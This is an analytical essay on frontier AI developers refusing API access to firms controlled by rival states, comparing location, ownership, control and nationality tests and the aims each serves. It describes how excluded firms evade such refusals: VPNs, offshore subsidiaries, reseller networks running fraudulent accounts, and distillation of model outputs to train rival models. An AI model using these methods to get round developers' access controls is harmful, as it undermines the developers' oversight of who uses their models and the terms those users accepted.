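# Refusing Frontier AI Model Access to Firms Controlled by Rival States

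## How frontier models are sold and what a refusal of access covers

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models available at a given time. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build such models and sell access to them to businesses in much of the world. OpenAI offers no service in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Anthropic does not serve China either, and since 2025 it has refused companies under Chinese control wherever they are registered. OpenAI and Google do sell to some foreign subsidiaries of Chinese groups. How much a refusal achieves depends on how the model reaches the customer, because another company often sells the developer's model, and the company that pays may not be the one that uses it.

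### From the customer to the model and back

Access through an application programming interface, or API, lets a customer use a model over the internet without ever receiving the model itself. For example, a trading firm that wants a model to check its software for errors can write a short program that sends a piece of code and an instruction to the developer's servers. The program also sends a key, a secret string of characters that identifies the firm's account. The servers run the model, return its reply and charge the account. One request and its reply make an exchange, and developers report covert use by the number of exchanges.

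If the firm buys directly from the developer, the developer has the name and payment details the firm supplied, and the network address, time and text of each request. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes linking accounts through network addresses, shared payment methods and the technical data attached to requests, in one case tracing them to individual researchers. But a network address is weak evidence of a user's location, and it doesn't show who owns the firm. A virtual private network (VPN) routes traffic through a computer elsewhere, so the developer sees that computer's address instead of the user's. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) reported that many developers in China reached OpenAI's tools through VPNs and other means.

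The same firm can often buy the same model from a cloud company, a business that rents out computing services. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models and Anthropic's model Claude through its Azure platform. The cloud company then holds the contract and bills the buyer, so what the developer knows about the buyer depends largely on what the cloud company collects and passes on. Even the cloud company may know only which office signed the contract. The Insider's *FT*, a Russian outlet's summary of a Financial Times investigation, describes companies registered in Singapore that bought API access to Claude on Azure, which staff in mainland China then used over their employers' internal networks. Such requests can look to the seller as if they come from a Singapore office.

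A software firm may also stand between the developer and the users. With the developer's permission, it builds a product on the model, such as a coding assistant, and forwards its users' requests under its own key. The developer's customer is the software firm, which is better placed to know the users because they have accounts with it, though it does not always know them well. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a software developer whom OpenAI warned about traffic from countries where it offers no service. He wanted to comply, but he used several keys for different projects and could not tell which of them carried the traffic.

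All these sellers have the developer's permission, but some resellers, meaning businesses that buy model access and sell it on, do not. A transfer station is an unauthorised reseller that takes requests from a country where the developer refuses service and relays them through accounts registered abroad. Its operator knows who pays and can read whatever passes through, while the developer sees what look like many separate customers in permitted countries. Anthropic says that one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant for training rival models with unrelated ones.

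Every extra seller puts the end user one step further from the developer, so a refusal of access depends heavily on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a seller tries to establish who a customer is, and who stands behind it, before and during service. A company's beneficial owner is the person or firm that ultimately owns or controls it, through any intermediaries. Banks have long made KYC checks, and US chip rules now rely on them too. In a January 2026 Federal Register rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, allowed certain chips to go to China on several conditions, including that the recipient runs "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

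### What a developer can withdraw and what a buyer keeps

A developer that sells API access keeps the model on its own servers or a cloud partner's. It can close an account, disable a key or reject all traffic from a country, and the customer's next request fails.

A refusal of access can cover only models whose developers have kept the weights private. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine a model's replies. When a developer publishes them, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can copy, run and alter it. The developer has no account to close and cannot recall the copies if it changes its mind. An excluded company can therefore still use any open-weight model it can find, including those of Chinese developers.

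Withdrawing access also affects only future use. The buyer keeps the work it has already received, such as a corrected program, a translated contract or a market analysis. It also keeps text it can use to train its own model.

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a small example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers produced by OpenAI's o1 model. They translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then used these examples to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In this kind of training, software repeatedly compares the student's output with the examples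 and slightly adjusts the student's parameters until its answers resemble the teacher's. The student then runs without the teacher. If OpenAI had cut off all access the next day, the researchers would still have had the examples and the trained model.

Distillation is attractive partly because it saves money. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team pays for one expensive answer and can then use it repeatedly. But distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the developer of the student model still needs advanced computing power.

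Distillation is also an ordinary method, which Anthropic calls "widely used and legitimate", noting that the leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. No general law forbids it. The dispute is over permission, since OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms contain a similar restriction. When US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in July 2026, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique, according to The Straits Times, and said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property. A seller can seldom tell the purpose of a single request, because a request for a careful data analysis looks the same whether the customer wants the analysis or an example for training.

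### Contract terms, export controls and rules on rented chips

Most of these refusals rest on contract. A developer's terms of service list the countries it serves and forbid use in every other country or territory, known as an unsupported region. The developer enforces these terms itself, without government involvement, usually by cutting off service. OpenAI's guidelines, Bloomberg reported, allow it to block or suspend accounts in unsupported regions. A developer could in principle also sue a customer for breach of contract. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, again drawing on the Financial Times, reports that the workarounds Chinese firms used to reach Claude broke Anthropic's terms but neither US nor Chinese law.

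Contract terms also differ between developers. OpenAI and Google confirmed in 2026 that they supply Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* (2026). The Pentagon lists all three parents as tied to the Chinese military, but the listing does not bar them from buying model access, and the sales are legal.

Under export control law, BIS can require a licence before anyone sends controlled goods, software or technology to a given country or company. It also keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to which nobody may export controlled US items without a licence. A seller that breaks the rules risks fines under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and prison if the breach was wilful. A foreign company risks being added to the Entity List, which can cut it off from American suppliers. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary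 Scott Bessent threatened Chinese firms with listing and sanctions for covert distillation on an industrial scale that crosses into theft of intellectual property.

Export law fits API access badly because it was developed for things that cross a border, and the model does not move. BIS previously advised that a company providing computing capacity was outside the export rules because it shipped no commodity, software or technology to the user, according to the law firm briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (WilmerHale, 2026). The advice did not concern models, but its reasoning would seem to apply to them too. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a control on exporting model weights, but the government never enforced the rule, and BIS removed the control in November 2026, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access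 to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out.

Separate rules restrict remote compute access, which means renting advanced AI chips in a data centre instead of buying them. A company that rents enough chips can train its own model or run an open-weight one without permission from OpenAI or Anthropic. BIS enforces these rules too, but against the businesses that supply the chips and run the data centres.

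A November 2026 rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence when a supplier knows that chips will go to a data centre that gives certain companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in US export rules. It covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Operators already above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days or face restrictions on future chip exports. According to the law firm Jones Day's briefing *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers must ask who the data centre's customers are, and a refusal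 or inability to answer counts as a warning sign.

In recent BIS texts, "super intelligence" means AI. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it referred to AI chips as "super intelligence (SI)" chips. An executive order of 29 September 2026, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, tells federal agencies to use the new term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents other than statutes. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system better than humans at every mental task, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warns of confusion between the two meanings.

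### From country blocks to a rule on chips, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI had left China off its list of supported countries well before it did much to stop developers there from using its models. The Chinese authorities had long blocked the ChatGPT app, but many developers could still use the API. In June 2024 OpenAI sent memos to developers in China, and a spokeswoman said the company was taking "additional steps" to block API traffic from unsupported regions. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) gave the starting date as 9 July and named China, North Korea, Iran and Russia among the countries affected. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* confirmed that the block took effect that day. OpenAI gave no specific reason. Alibaba and Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, had already posted notices inviting developers to switch to their models.

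The block covered only OpenAI's own sales. OODA Loop reported that July that, according to Microsoft, nothing had changed for eligible Azure customers in China, so a Chinese company cut off by OpenAI could still buy OpenAI's models through Azure. In October, Microsoft ended subscriptions for individuals on the mainland but kept its enterprise customers, according to Feng's *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China*. Microsoft attributed the change to local regulatory requirements.

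On 4 September 2025 Anthropic added an ownership test, which excludes companies based on who owns them, wherever they are registered. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the test covers, among others, any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. In June 2026 the US government issued an order restricting two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a Russian newspaper's report, says that Anthropic was negotiating from 12 June to restore access and announced a partial lifting on 27 June. The rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

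## Deciding whether to refuse these customers: aims, costs and objections

A developer that refuses customers loses revenue, and which customers it should refuse depends on its aim. If it wants to keep a model from a foreign army, it needs to worry about a Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore only if the studio might pass something on to the army. If it wants to stop rivals from copying the model, it has to watch competitors in California as well as in Beijing. Companies and officials often cite several of these aims at once, but a rule that serves one may do nothing for another.

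### The reasons Anthropic gave in 2025

Anthropic's first argument for its ownership test was that companies controlled by authoritarian states, such as China, face legal demands to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and find it hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their employees would prefer. A subsidiary of such a company abroad could therefore use Claude to develop applications that end up serving a hostile army or intelligence service. It could also use Claude to improve its own models, for example by distillation, and then compete with technology companies in the United States and allied countries.

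Anthropic said subsidiaries could do all this but named no company that had. Five months later, it accused three Chinese developers of distillation. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Anthropic's allegation, based on its own figures, that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

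Those reasons include four aims: denying tools to armies and intelligence services, avoiding situations where a state can demand data, stopping rivals from training on Claude, and protecting American companies' markets. Officials in Washington have also worried about open-weight models. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* mentions reports in July 2026 that the US government was considering banning or restricting foreign open models, which developers often build through distillation.

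### Whom each aim would exclude

Anthropic's leadership wanted above all to limit Beijing's military and intelligence use of its technology, judging by an executive's comments to the Financial Times reported in Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). To do this, a developer has to exclude the armed forces, the intelligence services and every company that supplies them, but it has no complete list of the suppliers. Semafor cites a Wall Street Journal report that a wide array of companies help the Chinese army, on projects ranging from underwater drones to combat decisions. A developer that cannot tell these suppliers from other Chinese firms has some reason to refuse all Chinese firms.

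Ownership is a poor guide to the most hostile users, though. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive says the company shut down cyberattacks sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party whose operators had tried to misuse Claude (Amodei, 2026). Such attackers are unlikely to open an account in the name of a Chinese parent company.

A refusal would succeed if an army or intelligence service did some task worse, or later, than it would have with the model. The number of closed accounts doesn't measure that. An army can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so a refusal takes away only the frontier model's advantage over that one. A few surviving accounts might also be enough to search a program for flaws, because that takes far fewer exchanges than a large distillation campaign.

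Another concern is that a state could force a customer to hand over data. A company that uses a model holds its own requests, the model's replies and, if it has built a product on the model, whatever its users typed. A state with power over the company can demand any of this, and that power depends on where the company has staff, offices and assets as well as on who owns it. According to Fortune (2026), Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese origins, had registered in Singapore, but its continued presence in China was enough for Beijing to claim jurisdiction. Sebastian Wiendieck, a lawyer at the firm ROEDL, said regulators had "looked straight through the Singapore holding structure".

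The Manus case supports Anthropic's claim that registration abroad gives little protection, although it concerned the sale of a company to an American buyer rather than a demand for data. It also suggests a majority-ownership test is too narrow for this aim. Such a test would admit a start-up with engineers in Beijing but foreign shareholders, or an American manufacturer with a large office in Shanghai.

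A refusal also protects less data than it may seem to. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, runs a coding tool called Trae from Singapore. Chang and Hsiao report in *Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled entities from accessing Claude models* that Trae removed Claude immediately after the new rule. But programmers who stayed with Trae still sent it their code, whichever model answered them. The refusal succeeds only if the state ends up without something useful that it could have got through Claude, and ByteDance could get the code either way.

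If the aim is to stop rivals from training on a model's outputs, the customer's nationality is irrelevant. OpenAI's new usage policy, in force from 20 November 2026, applies to every customer. According to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026), it forbids customers to turn OpenAI's models or their outputs into training data or practice tasks for a competing system, or to use them to score, rank or correct a rival model's training material. The ban also covers anyone who commissions such work or does it for someone else, so it applies to both a developer that hires a contractor to collect the answers and the contractor.

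OpenAI also restricts access based on conduct. It suspended users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026), while its general policy still allowed sales to Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. An ownership test would have excluded the subsidiary from the start, but it would also have excluded Chinese-owned banks and shops that train no models, and it would not have affected rivals in other countries. The advantage of an ownership test is that the seller does not have to work out how each customer intends to use the answers. The aim is for rivals to gain less from the developer's outputs. A fall in suspicious requests is only indirect evidence of that, because rivals may not need many answers. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University needed only about 5,000 from o1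 for their small project.

Delaying open-weight models requires excluding developers that publish their weights, whatever their country. OpenAI, for example, publishes the weights of some models. But Chinese laboratories now release many of the strongest open models, so a rule against them would cover much of the problem. In almost every month of 2026, the largest and best open model from a Chinese laboratory was larger than any released by an American laboratory, according to an August report by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quotes the report in *OpenAI CFO’s claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026).

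The measure of success is how many months pass between an ability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Companies could use those months, for instance, to repair software flaws that the closed model can find. A single laboratory can end the delay for everyone by obtaining the closed model's outputs and publishing a model trained on them. This kind of training is called distillation, and how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from it is disputed.

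China's proposed export controls may do more for this aim than any American refusal. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the Chinese government's October 2026 proposal to control the transfer abroad of certain advanced models. The criteria include training that takes 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, at least two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The controls would not apply to API access. If the rules stop Chinese companies from publishing their strongest weights, users elsewhere will wait longer for comparable open models, but the Chinese army would still have access to the models at home.

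A developer that wants only to protect its market should refuse direct competitors and sell to everyone else, including a Chinese-owned shipping company, which is only a source of income. The refusal succeeds if it stops competitors from taking more business than the developer gives up by refusing them, measured over a period long enough for them to build their own substitutes.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

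The executive who spoke to the Financial Times in September 2025 expected the ownership test to cost Anthropic "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. In February 2026, Amodei put the sum at "several hundred million dollars". He later said this had been a significant fraction of the company's revenue at the time, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic says blocking China from Claude cost it hundreds of millions*. All three statements come from Anthropic's management, and none shows how the loss was calculated or what period it covers.

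The 2025 figure was a forecast, and the actual loss may have been smaller. The Financial Times found in 2026 that some of the excluded companies kept using Claude through other routes, and whoever held those accounts was still paying for them. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with 15 years' experience at international firms in China, also expected little immediate commercial effect. In TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), he said that American providers already faced barriers in the Chinese market and that the affected companies had already been choosing local AI.

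Anthropic also lost at least one researcher, Yao, who had joined in October 2024 and worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributes about 40% of his decision to leave to the company's "anti-china statements". He objected in particular to its description of China as an "adversarial nation", a phrase from the announcement of the ownership test. One departure is a small loss compared with the revenue, but AI companies recruit from a limited pool of specialists, many of whom are Chinese.

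### The turn to Chinese and open models

Zhipu saw the refusal as a chance to win customers, as it had when OpenAI tightened its block in 2024. On 5 September 2025, the day after Anthropic's announcement, it offered to move Claude's API customers to its own model, GLM-4.5. They only had to change the web address their software sent requests to, according to TelecomLive's *China’s AI startup Zhipu offers plan for Claude AI users to migrate* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* adds that Zhipu included 20 million free tokens, the short pieces of text developers use to measure usage, and a coding package at a fraction of Claude's price.

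Chinese commentators concluded that the ban would help China's own developers. A commentary in Science and Technology Daily (2025), a state newspaper, argued that it would not stifle the country's AI industry and that far-sighted companies would not rely on American models. It compared the ban with American restrictions on chips, quoting a Reddit user who thought these had only spurred China to innovate. The ban could plausibly help Chinese developers, since each customer who switches to one brings it income and experience of what businesses need. But an anonymous comment is not evidence of how much either restriction has helped them.

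The government's June 2026 order denying Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals gave the objection better support. Within days, Zhipu promised to publish its newest model, GLM-5.2, and said "cutting-edge intelligence should not belong to only a few" (Quartz, 2026). In *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, the South China Morning Post columnist Lo (2026) argued that the order drew the world's attention to China's open alternatives.

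Usage figures seem to support his view. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* draws on data from OpenRouter, an American service through which users, mostly engineers, switch between more than 400 models. At the start of 2026, Chinese models on the service processed fewer than half as many tokens as American ones. In the last week of June they processed 25 trillion. But they had already overtaken American models several times since February, so the order cannot explain the whole rise. Anthropic's ownership test also does not exclude these users, who were free to choose, so the figures show more about how a sweeping order unsettles permitted customers than about where excluded companies go.

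Some American critics object to restriction as a strategy. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, favours spreading a technology so widely that the rest of the world comes to depend on it, rather than guarding it. Alvin Graylin of Stanford and Jon Rosenwasser of Four Corners Analysis argue in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. They would put the effort into regulating AI at home.

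Defenders of the refusal can point out that Chinese companies still wanted Claude after the ban. The Free Press Journal reports that Ant gave employees corporate accounts linked to its Singapore entity and that ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions. Companies with an equally good model at home would be unlikely to do this. So the ban withheld something valuable from those who obeyed it, but these workarounds are also evidence that many did not obey it.

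Refused companies can switch to another developer, and how much this matters depends on Anthropic's aim. If Anthropic wants to avoid handling data that Beijing can demand, refusing a company achieves that even if the company moves to Zhipu. If it wants to delay open-weight models, the move works against that aim, because the company's fees now support a developer that publishes its weights.

### Losing sight of the customer

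OpenAI defends its sales to Chinese-owned subsidiaries by arguing that nationality alone should not decide who may buy, and that it sells where it can monitor for misuse, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026). OpenAI can suspend a customer under contract, as it did with the users affiliated with Alibaba, but it can no longer monitor one that moves to a transfer station or an open-weight model.

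The argument is stronger for distillation than for military use or compelled data, because someone who collects answers for training may send thousands of requests in a recognisable pattern. A military contractor that asks for help with a navigation program may look like any other engineering firm, and OpenAI cannot see what happens to the code afterwards or whether a state demands a copy. A customer can also use its named account for harmless work and a hidden one for the rest. In the same News International report, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, disagrees with OpenAI and argues for controls.

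Monitoring can also drive customers away. Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*. The ban followed reports of hidden code in the tool that could flag users in China or with links to a Chinese laboratory. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the code was a March experiment to counter account abuse and distillation, and that stronger safeguards had since replaced it. Anthropic's rules already excluded Alibaba, so Anthropic lost no permitted customer. But a permitted customer that discovered similar code might leave, and OpenAI's approach depends on keeping such customers where it can monitor them.

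### Harmless companies and people

Anthropic's ownership test applies to companies whether or not they have done anything wrong. A Chinese-owned hospital group in Malaysia would fall under the same rule as a weapons supplier. When Trae dropped Claude, programmers who used the tool also lost access to the model, whatever their nationality or employer.

Anthropic replies that good intentions offer no protection, because a state can compel a company even if its staff would rather refuse. If so, checking each company's record would not help much, since the danger is what the state may demand later. This argument is strongest for customers that would receive something worth demanding, and much weaker for a restaurant chain that uses Claude to write menus. Anthropic's announcement made no exception for low-risk uses.

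The ownership test applies to companies and organisations, not individuals, so on its own it does not exclude a Chinese citizen who works for a French company in Paris. The government order of June 2026 did exclude people by nationality, even Anthropic's own foreign employees, as CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user, including Americans. The order is a good argument against excluding people by nationality, but it is not a fair objection to Anthropic's own rule, because the government issued it.

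### Commercial motives and the defence of distillation

Chinese officials say that American companies present their commercial interests as security interests. After the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models on an industrial scale, China's commerce ministry responded on 9 September 2026 that some American AI companies were abusing their market dominance through "overly broad geographic restrictions" and other unfair terms. It also said that Washington was tying the interests of individual companies to national security by having security agencies make the accusation (statement in Global Times, *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*). The foreign ministry dismissed the accusations as unfounded smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

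Some Chinese analysts agree. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) cites Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who thinks the Americans conflate commerce with security. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, said in October that OpenAI had moved from openness to protecting its market, though he was responding to a warning about Chinese models from OpenAI's finance chief, not to refusals of access. Critics can also point to Amodei's record. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted that he called for technological sanctions on China particularly after DeepSeek, a competitor, surprised Silicon Valley with an advanced model in 2025.

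Amodei replies that Anthropic acted against its short-term commercial interest without being told to. This is some evidence that it wasn't acting out of self-interest, but a company may give up sales to hold back a rival or win a government's goodwill. Amodei cited the lost revenue while defending Anthropic in a dispute with the US Department of War, a customer it hoped to keep.

The breadth of the rule is better evidence on Anthropic's side. It excludes many companies that buy AI but do not compete with Anthropic, which makes little sense if the only purpose is to protect its market. OpenAI and Google have similar commercial interests, and they chose to sell. Their sales also weaken the ministry's complaint about dominance, since a company that Anthropic refuses can often buy a comparable model from them. Anthropic probably had several motives, and it listed competition among its reasons.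 A commercial motive does not make the security argument false, but it is a good reason to want evidence from a source other than Anthropic.

Chinese officials defend distillation as standard practice and allege a double standard. The commerce ministry said in July 2026 that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and in September that the companies' own research reports disclosed this. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to act against Chinese AI companies.

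Anthropic objects to false accounts and broken terms. Chen and Li report that the American agencies call the technique itself legitimate, though they also raised military concerns. The comparison with American use of Chinese models is therefore incomplete. A developer that publishes its weights invites others to use them, subject to the licence, while Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models on Claude. The cases would be the same only if American companies had broken a Chinese developer's terms or hidden who they were, and the ministry has not identified such a case in its statements.

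Anthropic's own conduct makes its complaint about distillation harder to accept. Lichtenberg notes that it agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading books from pirate libraries to train its models. Critics saw hypocrisy in Anthropic objecting to distillation after it had taken other people's writing. The settlement doesn't entitle anyone to open fraudulent accounts, but it weakens Anthropic's claim to be defending a principle. Even a good defence of distillation answers only the complaint about training. The justification for refusing access to keep Claude from an army doesn't depend on whether anyone has distilled a model.

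The table sets out what each aim would require if a developer pursued it alone.

| Aim | Whom to exclude | Test of success | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny tools to armies and intelligence services | The services, their suppliers and their fronts, in any country | They perform a task worse or later than they would with the model | Lost sales to many firms with no military ties |
| Avoid data that a state can demand | Every firm within the state's legal reach, including foreign firms with staff there | The state obtains nothing useful that it could have had through the model | Lost sales to multinationals as well as local firms |
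| Stop rivals from training on outputs | Anyone who builds a competing model, and their contractors | Rivals' models gain less from the outputs | Monitoring how all customers use the model |
| Delay similar open-weight models | Developers that publish weights, and anyone who passes outputs to them | More months between the closed model and an open equivalent | Fees from excluded firms go to developers that publish weights |
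| Protect the developer's market | Direct competitors only | Business kept from rivals exceeds the sales given up | Rivals' fees, and a stronger incentive for them to build substitutes |

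## Writing the rule: location, ownership, control or nationality

Even after a developer decides whom to exclude, it needs a rule that its sales staff, software and cloud partners can apply to unfamiliar customers. The rule can depend on the user's location or nationality, or on who owns or controls the firm. These tests often give different results. A French engineer at the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group would be allowed access under a rule based on location or nationality, but refused it under a rule based on ownership.

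### What each test misses and whom it wrongly excludes

A location test is the easiest to write. Anthropic's (2024) terms for Google Cloud customers allowed use of Claude only in countries and regions that Anthropic supported. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore could comply by keeping its users there. The same condition excluded a Danish drug company's Shanghai office and an American trying to use Claude on a trip to Beijing.

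Location can also mean the billing country, the data-centre region or the place where the user is. To use Claude through Azure, a Microsoft customer needs a billing account in a country where Anthropic sells its models and a project in one of two data-centre regions, in the eastern United States or Sweden. Neither condition depends on where the user is. A developer that wants to keep its model out of a country has to base the rule on the user's location, though a VPN can disguise it.

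An ownership test deals with the Singapore subsidiary, because the place of registration no longer matters. A percentage threshold also looks objective, because two people reading the same share register should reach the same answer. But a state can have power over a company through the company's staff and offices, whoever the shareholders are. A reseller with local owners passes the test even if all its customers are in Shenzhen, and so does a shell company whose registered owner secretly holds the shares for someone else. The test also wrongly excludes companies whose Chinese owner only collects dividends.

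A control test most closely matches Anthropic's worry that a parent company under pressure from Beijing will pass that pressure on to its subsidiary. But no share register records control. It may rest on voting rights, loan terms, board seats or a family tie, and two careful reviewers could disagree about the same company. Customers may not know whether they are allowed to buy, and the test misses control held through a secret agreement. An overcautious reviewer might also turn away a company because a Chinese bank has an ordinary right to call in its loan.

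The US government's order of June 2026 excluded people by nationality, but Anthropic's ordinary rules for individuals depend on location. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) limit users to supported regions and set a minimum age, but the conditions for opening and using an account do not mention nationality. *Identity verification on Claude* lists the reasons Anthropic may ban an account after an identity check, which include opening the account from an unsupported location but not holding a particular passport.

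A nationality test would exclude a Chinese scientist who has lived in Canada for twenty years but would not stop a laboratory in Shenzhen from getting its account through a Malaysian employee. A state can sometimes put pressure on citizens abroad through relatives at home. That is a reason for care with people who handle sensitive work, but a weak reason to refuse every customer from one country, especially as a passport does not show who employs its holder.

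### The wording of Anthropic's rule

On 4 September 2025 Anthropic barred any organisation whose "ownership structures" subject it to control from a place where Claude is not available, wherever the organisation operates. This includes entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". The general wording is a control test, limited to control that comes from ownership, while the 50% threshold measures the size of the ownership stake.

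News reports mostly repeated the ownership figure. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, for example, described a ban on companies with a majority owner in those countries. If 50% is the limit, a Chinese group can make a foreign affiliate eligible by reducing its stake to 49%. If the figure is only an example, selling shares may not help, because the remaining stake could still give the group control.

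Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* support reading it as an example, since they provide that the word "including" is "not limiting". That clause governs the contract, not the announcement, but the announcement described a change to the company's terms.

The word "headquartered" lets Anthropic's rule cover a group that registers its top company in the Cayman Islands but runs it from Shenzhen, which a rule based on registration would miss. But Anthropic did not define a headquarters, so a group whose board meets in Singapore while its engineers work in Hangzhou could claim either city.

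"Unsupported regions" covers more than rival states, because Anthropic excludes places for legal and regulatory reasons as well as for security. Anthropic justified the rule by citing the powers of authoritarian governments, but the rule also applies to a company whose parent is based in a country excluded on purely legal grounds.

In its announcement, Anthropic did not explain how to count a stake held through a chain of companies, or whether to add up the stakes of several excluded owners. The plural "companies" is weak evidence for adding them up, because a sentence about several "entities" would probably use the plural anyway.

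The treatment of individual owners is also unclear, because the share count includes only stakes held by companies. If one person living in Beijing owns all of a Singapore firm, no company headquartered in China owns any of it. The general wording could still exclude the firm, since its owner controls it from China. The same reasoning would apply to a firm owned directly by a Chinese ministry.

The commercial terms' clauses on permitted use, suspension and exports do not resolve these questions. The clauses contain no percentage and require customers to comply with a separate Supported Regions Policy.

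The uncertainty is more of a problem for customers than for Anthropic. Under the terms, Anthropic may suspend a customer once it reasonably believes the customer is breaking its policies, and it may end any contract for convenience with 30 days' notice. Courts often read an unclear clause against the party that wrote it, but the terms provide that neither side counts as the drafter. An exact limit would help a company that has a large Chinese shareholder and wants to build a product on Claude. It would also help a Chinese group decide how many shares to sell.

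### The terms of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI

In July 2026 Anthropic described itself as the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including subsidiaries registered outside China, according to The Free Press Journal. The claim is well supported for two of its main competitors, OpenAI and Google, which have both confirmed that they sell to Chinese groups' subsidiaries in Singapore. Those confirmations are better evidence than any company's written terms because they describe what the companies do.

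OpenAI's published rule matches its practice. OpenAI lists the countries and territories where it supports its API, and warns that it may block or suspend the accounts of those who use the service, or offer it to others, anywhere else. The warning applies to both users and resellers, regardless of who owns them. OpenAI also restricts conduct by banning the use of outputs to train competing models.

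Microsoft is harder to classify because it sells other developers' models. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's ban also covers organisations that reach Claude through a cloud company. But Microsoft's instructions for Claude on Azure set a condition on the billing account's country, and mention Anthropic's Supported Regions Policy only as something that may affect availability in the buyer's region. A Chinese-owned company with a billing account in Singapore can meet Microsoft's stated condition and still break Anthropic's rule. When the rule was announced, Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic had not yet explained how it would enforce it where cloud resellers were involved.

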